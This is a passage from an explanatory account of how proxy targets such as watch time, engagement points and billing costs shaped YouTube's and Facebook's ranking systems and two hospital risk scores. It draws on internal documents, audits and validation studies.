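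To select candidates, the software represented each video as a list of 256 numbers. Training adjusted the lists so that they helped predict what people would watch next. For each user, the software averaged the lists for up to 50 recently watched videos, did the same for up to 50 recent searches, and added facts such as age, location and type of device. The first network turned all this into a list of 256 numbers for the user. Multiplying the user's list by a video's list, entry by entry, and adding up the results gave a matching score. The predicted chance that the user would watch video *i* next was

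chance of video *i* = e^(score of *i*) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all videos

If there were only three videos, with scores of 3, 2 and 0, the chances would be about 71%, 26% and 4%. When someone opened YouTube, the software only had to find the videos with the highest scores, without calculating the chances.

The engineers trained this stage on videos that people had finished watching. Thumbs-up ratings and survey answers are more direct measures of whether someone liked a video, but the engineers had far more data on viewing. They also took the same number of examples from each user so that a small group of heavy viewers would not dominate.

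The ranking stage had only a few hundred videos to score, so it could use much more information about each one. It drew on hundreds of facts, such as how many videos the user had watched from the same channel and when they had last watched one on the same topic. If YouTube had recently suggested a video and the user had ignored it, the video moved down the list.

This network learned from earlier occasions when YouTube had shown someone a video. Each showing without a click counted once, and each click counted in proportion to the minutes watched. A model trained this way learns to estimate the ratio

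minutes watched ÷ showings without a click

For the cookery lesson in the table, this ratio is 240 ÷ 970, or 0.247. The actual average watch time is 240 ÷ 1,000, or 0.240 minutes per showing. The two are close because most showings do not lead to a click, so the ratio serves as an estimate of expected watch time.

The engineers also compared networks of different sizes. They paired videos that a user had clicked with videos the same user had ignored, and measured the share of watch time that belonged to pairs the model ranked in the wrong order. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) reports that the simplest version, a weighted sum much like the formulas that Dawes studied, got 41.6% wrong, while the largest network still got 34.6% wrong. The test did not measure whether users were glad to have watched a video, and the engineers acknowledged that they rarely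 knew whether users were truly satisfied.

### Tests that reward the measured number

YouTube tested versions of its software on old data, but Covington and colleagues made the final choice with A/B tests, because a version that did well on old data did not always do well with live users. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. Randomisation makes this a strong way to find out whether a change caused a difference in clicks or watch time.

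If a company keeps the versions that raise watch time and drops the rest, the feed gradually becomes better at holding attention, whatever its engineers intend. Twenty changes that each add 0.5% increase watch time by about 10%. Some may work by helping people find better videos and others by exploiting anger or habit, but the company keeps both kinds because it judges them only by watch time.

Rare harms are also much harder to detect than small changes in time spent. Suppose a company tries a new ranking formula on 1 million users for two weeks and compares them with 1 million others. People spend an average of 40 minutes a day on the site, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and the new formula adds 12 seconds to the average. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of only 3 or 4 seconds, so the gain is easy to detect.

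Suppose the formula also raises the number of users who suffer some serious harm in those two weeks from 100 per million to 120. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 15 cases between the groups, so even a company that counted every case could not be confident that the formula caused the increase. If it then gave the formula to 1 billion users, there would be 20,000 extra cases every two weeks. The company may not count such cases, because its data contain little evidence of harm that happens away from the screen.

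Slow harms are also easy to miss, since a two-week test cannot detect an effect that takes a year to develop. Such a test also cannot show how video creators will respond. YouTube's 2012 post mentions that some creators had deliberately shortened their videos, and others had lengthened them, to try to rank higher. Creators have little reason to adapt to a formula that only a small share of viewers get, so the test mostly measures how viewers react to existing videos.

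Managers' hunches would be no better at detecting rare harms, so these limits are not a reason to return to them. Companies can also measure more than clicks and time. In August 2016 Facebook began predicting which posts people would find informative, using ratings from a panel of users who scored stories from one to five, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016). By 2019 YouTube's ranking software was predicting likes and dismissals as well as clicks and time spent, according to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019). Each of these measures is still a proxy, but a feed that balances several may be harder to exploit than one that relies on watch time alone.

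### Facebook removes its Trending editors

Facebook's Trending feature, launched in January 2014, was a list of popular news topics separate from the main feed. Facebook (2016) described how it worked in a letter to US Senator John Thune. Software queued subjects that people were suddenly posting about much more. Contractors then removed duplicates and topics with no real event behind them, such as #lunch, which spikes every day around noon. They rejected as many as half of the software's suggestions. They also wrote the headlines, and could make a topic more prominent if at least five of ten chosen news outlets were leading with it.

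In May 2016 the website Gizmodo published anonymous claims that the contractors had suppressed conservative news. Facebook examined more than 600 of their decisions and told Thune that it had found no systematic bias. The contractors had approved conservative and liberal topics at almost the same rate, and Donald Trump was one of the two topics they had accepted most often since early 2015. But Facebook was investigating itself and had no reliable records from before December 2014. It also found that until July 2015 a rule on acceptable sources may have excluded or delayed stories that major news organisations had not covered.

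In that letter Facebook still defended using people, saying software could not yet separate meaningful trends from gibberish. Three months later, on 26 August, it automated most of their work. Facebook said in *Search FYI* that writing summaries by hand made it hard to offer Trending to more people around the world. It said it had always planned to automate the feature but was acting sooner because of users' feedback, and that its staff would now make fewer individual decisions about topics. Facebook laid off 26 contract editors and curators and put engineers in charge, according to Lichterman (2016).

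Facebook had found no systematic bias to correct, so the change looks partly like a way to avoid further accusations. It is harder to allege party bias in a count of posts than in an editor's decision to reject a story. *Facebook changes 'Trending' feature to rely less on human editors* (Abutaleb, 2016) described the change as Facebook's latest attempt to stress its neutrality.

Three days later, the top story about the Fox News presenter Megyn Kelly falsely claimed that the channel had sacked her for supporting Hillary Clinton. The story apparently stayed at the top for several hours, according to Gadgets 360's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*. Facebook apologised and removed it from Trending. On 10 September, however, another page posted a nearly identical story that drew 13,000 reactions, according to Poynter.

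Reporters then logged every story that trended on four Facebook accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September. They found five that were plainly fake and three that were seriously inaccurate, according to The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*. One was a tabloid story claiming that the September 11 attacks were a controlled demolition. Facebook personalises its trending list, so the reporters could have missed other hoaxes.

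The reporters had no matching count from before the change, so their audit does not show how much worse Trending became. The software was also only part of the problem. Facebook had told the editors to verify each topic independently, but it told the engineers to accept any topic with three recent articles from any source, or with one recent article and five related posts. People still checked the list, but this rule left them little room for judgement, so a hoax that several websites had copied from one another could easily pass.

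Facebook dropped Trending in June 2018. It had said automation would help the feature reach more people, but Trending was available in only five countries and produced less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers, according to *Removing Trending From Facebook* (Hardiman, 2018). Facebook could remove it without losing much. A ranking system still ordered the main feed, which carried most of the advertising.

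### Children's videos on YouTube

On 4 November 2017 Sapna Maheshwari reported in the *New York Times* that disturbing videos had reached young children through YouTube Kids, an app that relied largely on software to select suitable videos. In one, imitations of *PAW Patrol* cartoon characters died, and one walked off a roof. Two days later the writer James Bridle published an essay, *Something Is Wrong on the Internet*, about the many strange and violent videos that used popular characters and strings of search terms to attract children.

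Watch time is an especially poor proxy for what is good for a small child. A three-year-old may keep watching something frightening because they don't know how to stop it, and the parent who would object is often in another room. The company receives a complaint only if an adult notices the video and reports it.

YouTube told the *New York Times* that in the previous 30 days it had removed as inappropriate less than 0.005% of the videos viewed in the app, or fewer than 1 in 20,000. That figure includes only the videos YouTube had caught. If 1 in 20,000 viewings were of such a video, a child who watched ten videos a day would have about a one in six chance of seeing at least one in a year.

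The evidence here is weaker than for the mammography software. Journalists showed that the videos existed and that some children had seen them, and YouTube removed many of the videos for breaking its rules. But the journalists did not measure how the videos affected the children.

YouTube responded by restricting or removing videos while continuing to let software recommend the rest. It said it would age-restrict unsuitable videos that used family characters, which would keep them out of the Kids app. Later in November it announced that it had closed more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos. In December its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said Google would have more than 10,000 people in 2018 working on content that might break its rules.

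In April 2018 YouTube announced that parents would be able to limit the Kids app to collections chosen by people instead of software. Human selection was practical for a small library, but parents had to turn the option on, and the version that relied on software remained the default. A year later YouTube was working on new ways to measure the quality of videos, but it would not tell Fortune whether it had stopped using watch time.

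## 2018 to 2021: What Facebook learned about its feed and which changes it declined

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told product teams to change the main feed's goal from helping users find relevant content to encouraging "more meaningful social interactions", according to Fortune (2018). Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that software would predict which posts users might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers and businesses.

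Facebook said it made the change for users' well-being. A month earlier, its *Hard Questions* (2017) had reviewed research on how social media affects people. Zuckerberg argued that passively watching videos was worse for users than interacting with people they knew, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

Facebook also had a less publicised reason for adopting the new measure. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before, and the company quickly settled on the measure in response in December 2017. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

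This second motive became public because Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, copied internal documents and gave them to Congress and the press in 2021. Many of them are short memos or slides meant for discussion, so they are better evidence of what employees believed than of whether those beliefs were correct.

### What earned points

According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30 points. The company multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It then arranged the feed to encourage as much of this interaction as possible.

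Suppose a holiday photo gets 100 likes and 3 significant comments, while a post attacking a politician gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 15 significant comments. Without the multipliers, the photo scores 100 + 90 = 190 points and the attack scores 20 + 100 + 450 = 570. Angry comments count as much as kind ones, so a post can score highly because people dislike it.

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in autumn 2018. His example was BuzzFeed's own list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments criticised BuzzFeed or argued about race. If Facebook classed all the comments as significant, they counted for as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He also had a commercial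 interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had largely worked as a business decision. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Huddleston (2018) reported in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* that Facebook was already publicising a fall in time spent by the end of January. That fall came at least partly from the earlier cut in viral videos.

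Facebook gave up minutes of passive viewing in exchange for comments and shares, which it expected to keep people coming back. The lost time shows that it was not simply trying to maximise time on the site.

Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and the new formula favoured close friends. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

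### Warnings from parties and staff

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told the company. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new formula. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

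These were the parties' own accounts, and a party that has turned nasty has a reason to blame Facebook. The researchers don't appear to have checked the Polish estimate by counting posts. Still, parties from several countries described the same incentive, which is the one the points would create.

Data scientists also wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". This comparison shows which posts were most likely to be harmful, but measuring how much harmful material the 2018 change added would require a comparison with feeds that still used the old formula. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades, long before the company existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that the feed caused polarisation as a whole, but the staff had made the narrower claim that the formula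 rewarded divisive posts.

Returning to a newest-first feed was an unattractive alternative. In a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", an employee answered "Probably", writing that people preferred ranked feeds and that use dropped immediately wherever Facebook switched ranking off. The employee's main worry, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, was that ranking hides posts from people a user has little in common with. The employee thought this let users add such people as friends without having to see their posts, which gave bad posts more people to spread through. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

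### Which fixes Facebook accepted

Most proposals therefore kept the ranking system and changed what it rewarded. The main ones appear below, with descriptions drawn from Hagey and Horwitz, Merrill and Oremus's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), and the Harvard working paper *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023).

| Proposal | Decision | Recorded reason or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count angry reactions for less | Refused in 2019, adopted in 2020 | Reluctance to value emotions differently; no loss of activity once the weight was zero |
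| Stop boosting civic and health posts likely to spread through chains of reshares | Adopted in spring 2020 | Early tests found less false content |
| Do the same for all topics | Limited to a few countries | Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of interactions |
| Put less weight on likely comments and shares for political posts | Wider tests announced in August 2021 | Facebook decided that the harm outweighed the benefit for sensitive topics |
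| Hide like counts | Dropped on Facebook; optional on Instagram from May 2021 | About 1% of Instagram's revenue in a test |
| Add staff to work on addiction, self-harm and bullying | Refused in 2021 | Staffing was "too constrained" |

The proposal about reshares concerned a part of the score called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), which raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 2% chance of resharing a post, and a reshare would produce 50 points of activity among other people. Downstream MSI adds 1 point to the post's score, while a 1% chance that the user writes a significant comment adds only 0.3. A post could therefore rank highly for someone who was unlikely to comment on it.

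Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg in April 2020 to remove the downstream boost more widely. According to her memo about the meeting, he was open to testing the idea but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This is her summary of his position, and published accounts give no figure for the interactions Facebook would have lost, but the memo is the clearest record of the company putting engagement ahead of a fix that had reduced false content in tests.

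A year later Facebook (2021) told the US Senate that it judged its product teams on safety as well as engagement. If a team's change raised both engagement and problematic content, it wrote, "we would not consider that organization successful". This may describe how managers rated their staff, but it is hard to reconcile with Stepanov's account of how Zuckerberg made this decision.

### The angry reaction

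Facebook's handling of the angry reaction is the best-documented case of the company delaying a fix and then finding that it had no downside. From 2017, Facebook counted each of its five new emoji reactions as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed stronger feeling. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises headlines about "five points for anger" for implying that Facebook had singled out anger, when love and laughter earned the same.

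The angry reaction was also rare. Users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for love and 63 billion for likes, according to an internal document from 2020. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have earned less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. But in 2019 data scientists found them "much more frequent" on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content.

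In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to four likes. In July 2019 staff proposed cutting the angry, "wow" and "haha" reactions to one like or zero, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types", an employee later wrote. One reason for caution, which another employee had pointed out, was that posts that make people angry can be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Staff raised the idea again later that year, and Facebook again left the weights unchanged.

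In 2020 Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes, and in September it set the weight of anger to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change, despite fears that engagement would fall. At about the same time, Facebook raised "love" and "sad" to two likes and began ignoring single-character comments, so the improvement may not all have come from the change to the angry reaction. If Facebook had run the same test a year earlier, it could have learned then that engagement would not fall.

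Facebook's other defence, pushing harmful posts down the feed, sometimes failed because of how it scored posts. If software classified a post as harmful, Facebook could halve its score. A typical post scored a few hundred, so halving usually moved it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, which was high enough to keep a post at the top even after halving.

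### Emergency settings for the 2020 election

Facebook prepared temporary restrictions for the 2020 US election, which staff called "Break the Glass" measures. It had already undone some of its safety efforts when rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and it hurriedly brought measures back that day. One of them capped the ranking weight on live video at 60. Facebook had let that weight rise as high as 600 to encourage people to broadcast, and this had helped several poor-quality videos spread extremely fast, according to an internal document that Merrill and Oremus quote.

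The restrictions show that Facebook could change its feed within hours when it wanted to. It is unclear how much good they did, because the company made many changes at once in the middle of a crisis. The Capitol riot also put Facebook at risk of hearings, regulation and lost advertisers. The slow spread of divisive posts in Poland carried much less risk for the company, even if it did comparable harm.

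### Myanmar

When Stepanov met Zuckerberg, Facebook was already limiting the downstream boost in only a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In Myanmar, it did so after the security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and village burning in August 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that there was enough information to investigate and prosecute senior military officials for genocide.

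Facebook could have contributed in two ways. It left hateful posts up for people to find and share, and its ranking system may also have amplified them by showing them to more people than would otherwise have seen them. Only amplification is a harm of delegating decisions to an algorithm, because failing to remove posts is mainly a failure of moderation, and a newest-first feed would have had the same problem.

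The UN mission's findings mostly concern Facebook's hosting of hate speech. The mission called Facebook a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. It did not determine how far posts had led to violence, which it said needed independent examination, and it regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar. The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further in March, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018).

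Facebook paid the consultancy BSR for a separate review. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) drew on two visits to Myanmar, talks with about 60 people there and interviews with Facebook staff. BSR kept editorial control but relied partly on information from Facebook, and stressed that its work was not an audit. Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar but no staff or offices there. BSR recommended that the company research how hate speech spread through its service, so the review did not settle the question of amplification either. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticised the review for avoiding the difficult questions the UN mission had raised.

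Facebook acknowledged in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the site to incite violence. It had since hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. In the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech, and its own systems or staff found 63% of these before a user reported them, up from 13% in late 2017. These figures cover only the hate speech Facebook caught, so they don't measure the share it missed.

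According to Fortune (2022), Facebook for years described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused. Amnesty International's *Myanmar*, also published in 2022, rejects this description and concludes that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" content that incited hatred of the Rohingya.

Facebook's ranking probably amplified some hateful posts about the Rohingya. Mosseri's announcement confirms that the feed already ranked posts partly by reactions, comments and shares before 2018, and inflammatory posts attract all three. But the violence began five months before Facebook introduced the "meaningful social interactions" change, so that change cannot have caused it. The public evidence also doesn't show how many more people saw hateful posts because of ranking, or whether any attack would have been avoided without it. The military and extremist Buddhist groups had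 been spreading hatred of the Rohingya by other means for years.

Facebook started to treat distribution as part of the problem. In November 2018 it said it would reduce the reach of possibly violent posts while staff reviewed them, and of sensational posts in Myanmar generally. Hate speech has persisted. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* reports that a later year of monitoring found 612 posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok that international law would allow or require a state to restrict.

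### Instagram's surveys of teenage girls

Facebook had far more information about teenagers on Instagram, whom its researchers surveyed repeatedly from 2019. In September 2021, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made some of the results public, including a slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

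The studies behind such statements varied greatly in size:

| Study | Who took part | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health "deep dive", October 2019 | 40 struggling teenagers in focus groups; about 2,600 teenagers surveyed in the US and UK | Focus groups blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression |
| "Hard life moments", November 2019 | 22,410 users of all ages in six countries; fewer than 150 teenage girls answered on body image | About one in three of those girls said Instagram made the problem worse |
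| Social comparison, April 2020 | 36,000 teenagers in the US, UK and India | 37% of girls often felt worse about their looks because of others' posts |
| Likes, celebrities and selfies, January 2021 | About 100,000 people in nine countries, 15,000 of them surveyed twice | People who saw more fashion posts and high like counts compared themselves more negatively |
| Appearance, February 2021 | 50,590 people in ten countries | 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their looks with others' |

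Facebook accused the newspaper of quoting selectively. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) pointed out that "one in three" referred only to girls who already had body image problems. Of these girls, 22% said Instagram helped and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues in the slide, more girls said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Among lonely girls, for example, 51% said it helped and 13% said it hurt.

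This reply is partly right. Facebook explained in notes added to the slides that the way the survey sent people to follow-up questions left some groups very small. One in three of fewer than 150 girls is fewer than 50, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of more than 7 percentage points. However, the newspaper had reported that the slide summarised research on girls "who experience the issues", a qualification that Facebook's own staff left out of the slide's heading.

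The newspaper reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the US traced them to Instagram. This was the most alarming figure, but also the weakest. In notes on the study, Facebook said that the calculation had left out teenagers who said none of their problems began on Instagram, which roughly doubled the percentages. Only 16 of the teenagers surveyed felt that their suicidal thoughts had started there.

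The later surveys covered tens of thousands of people and still found that over a third of girls often felt worse about their looks, so small samples cannot explain that result. But Facebook also stressed that these surveys, like the earlier studies, recorded only what people felt or what they believed had caused it. They cannot show how the same girls would have felt without Instagram. Girls who are already unhappy with their bodies may seek out fashion posts. Measuring the app's effect requires an experiment, and researchers outside the company later ran several on social media feeds.

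The surveys did give Facebook reason to investigate its ranking. A follow-up in March 2021 found that topics linked to feeling worse about one's body made up about a third of what teenage girls saw on Instagram, compared with a quarter for users generally. Girls saw five posts from the most popular accounts for each one from a friend, and those accounts were the main source of social comparison. When senators asked for its research in August 2021, Facebook did not provide these studies. It sent a six-page letter saying experts had reached no consensus on how much screen time was too much.

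### The test of hidden likes

Facebook tested one possible remedy for the anxiety that teenagers had said like counts caused them. In a project called Daisy, it hid the counts on other people's posts while letting users see their own. From 14 November to 25 December 2019, it gave this version to 12% of Instagram's monthly users. Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, and clicks on adverts fell by about 0.9%.

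The benefits were small. Users cared less about likes, and a separate analysis found that negative social comparison fell by 2%. But employees told Zuckerberg, in a presentation quoted by Wells and colleagues, that "we didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". Users also found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and many wanted to know.

The research team called the decision to launch "a judgment call". It cited enthusiastic reactions from policymakers, journalists and academics as a reason to go ahead. Executives argued that parents and the press would see Daisy as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. The team advised against launching on Facebook itself, where teenagers were only about 5% of users and older people worried less about likes. In two Australian tests on Facebook, with about 29,000 users in total, teenagers had responded much as they did on Instagram.

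Instagram planned to introduce Daisy in March 2020 but delayed it until May 2021, and then left it off by default. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* criticises this choice because some teenagers who would have benefited would never turn it on. That is true, but Daisy had not improved overall well-being, so the case for making it compulsory was weak. The paper's stronger criticism is that Facebook's teen research contained 70 recommendations and the company picked a minor one that would look good. Zuckerberg also rejected a 2019 proposal to disable filters that beautify users' faces, even though the head of Instagram and other senior executives supported it.

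## 2010s to 2026: Two hospital risk scores that failed in use

Facebook's staff could find out within weeks how a change to the ranking formula affected comments and revenue. Hospitals that bought risk scores in the same years usually knew much less about the effects of using them. Another company had built the score, often with data from other hospitals' patients, and many buyers never checked whether it worked on their own. Two scores became notorious after outside researchers obtained the data needed to test them. Hospitals used one to choose patients for extra help with managing their care, and the other to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. The developers of both had used billing records as a stand-in for illness.

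### A score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who gets one. Health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

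In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, using data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Each year the hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for its programme. Doctors of patients who scored above the 55th received some background information and a prompt to consider enrolment.

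The vendor had trained the score to predict the cost of each patient's care in a given year from the previous year's insurance claims, leaving race out of the inputs. The score treated Black and White patients alike as a forecast of cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so a hospital that compared the score with its bills would have found little wrong.

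But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The gap arose because Black patients received less care for the same amount of illness. Their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. For example, one woman with diabetes might see a specialist regularly and have costs of $9,000 a year, while another with equally severe diabetes can't easily leave work for appointments and has costs of $7,200. A score that predicts cost accurately will rank the first woman higher, although the second may need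 a care manager more.

All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that some Black patients distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

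Cost was an understandable target because the programme was partly meant to save money and insurers already recorded costs precisely. The rest of the industry used cost too. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used scores, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted spending.

### What a different target changed

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it overstates what a better score could achieve because the simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which nobody could know in advance. The simulation also didn't move up any of the sick White patients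 below the cut-off.

A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained new scores on the hospital's data, changing only what the scores predicted. When the score predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients above the 97th percentile were Black. When it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up, the share was 26.7%. The chronic-condition score was worse at finding expensive patients, since the group it selected accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. However, care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other costs, so the most expensive patients are not necessarily the ones who benefit most.

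Doctors made the final decision on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If they had picked the patients in each score band with the most predicted chronic conditions, it would have been 26.9%. This comparison doesn't show how doctors would have chosen without a score, because the scores had already determined which patients were brought to their attention. The older way of choosing patients may have been no fairer.

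The paper doesn't name the vendor, but news reports identified it as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The vendor repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The vendor then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758. This is the 84% reduction in bias that Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* describes. The figure came from a test on the vendor's data, so it doesn't show how many patients later received better care.

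The vendor had an unusually easy fix available, because it could keep the same claims data and methods, and hospitals could use the new score as they had used the old one. The study documents that sicker Black patients lost places to healthier White patients, but it didn't measure how many became more ill as a result.

### How Epic's sepsis model learned from doctors

Sepsis kills at least 350,000 American adults a year, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses. A program that reliably spotted sepsis a few hours before doctors did would be very valuable.

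Epic Systems sells the software in which many American hospitals keep their medical records. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside that software. The first version used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient, much like the formulas that Dawes studied, and turns the sum into a probability:

chance of sepsis = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−weighted sum))

The software calculated the score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record, and updated it every 15 minutes. Each hospital set its own alert threshold.

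Epic developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* and Healthcare Innovation. To train it, Epic used billing codes to identify which patients had sepsis and treated the moment a clinician intervened as the onset of sepsis, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*.

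Both choices made the model depend on what doctors already knew. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the hospital probably didn't bill for it, so the model was trained to treat that patient as not having sepsis. By the time a doctor intervened, the record often contained signs that the doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, which the first version of the model used as an input.

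Suppose, using invented weights, that a patient's temperature, pulse and blood results give a weighted sum of −3, which is a 5% chance of sepsis. A worried doctor orders an antibiotic, which adds 1.5 to the sum and raises the predicted chance to 18%, although the patient's body has not changed. If the doctor placed the order at 10:00, the alert appeared at 10:15 and the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis at noon, a simple test would credit the software with a warning of almost two hours, even though the doctor had noticed first. According to Tech Brew (2021), Karandeep Singh, who later helped evaluate the model, told the health news site STAT, "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

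### What the Michigan researchers found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model had an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

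At an alert threshold of 6, the model detected 33% of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays, nearly a fifth of the total, but only 12% of those involved sepsis.

Even some of the correct alerts would have been useless, because clinicians had already started treatment. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. That total includes cases that clinicians treated in time, although MedCity News describes the figure as 7% of the cases they missed. On these numbers, staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one the alert could have helped.

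Doctors and nurses were still looking for sepsis themselves, so the two-thirds of cases the model missed added harm only if staff relaxed because no alert had appeared. The study didn't test for that. The clearer problem was that the alerts took up staff's attention. Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, described a patient with lung disease whose breathlessness and rapid heartbeat set off the warning two or three times a day. Habib thought the repeated warnings made nurses worry that they were failing the patient. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

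Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one group of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good warning would be most useful in these hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the alert caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

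STAT found that the model's accuracy dropped substantially as the pandemic changed who was in hospital, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022).

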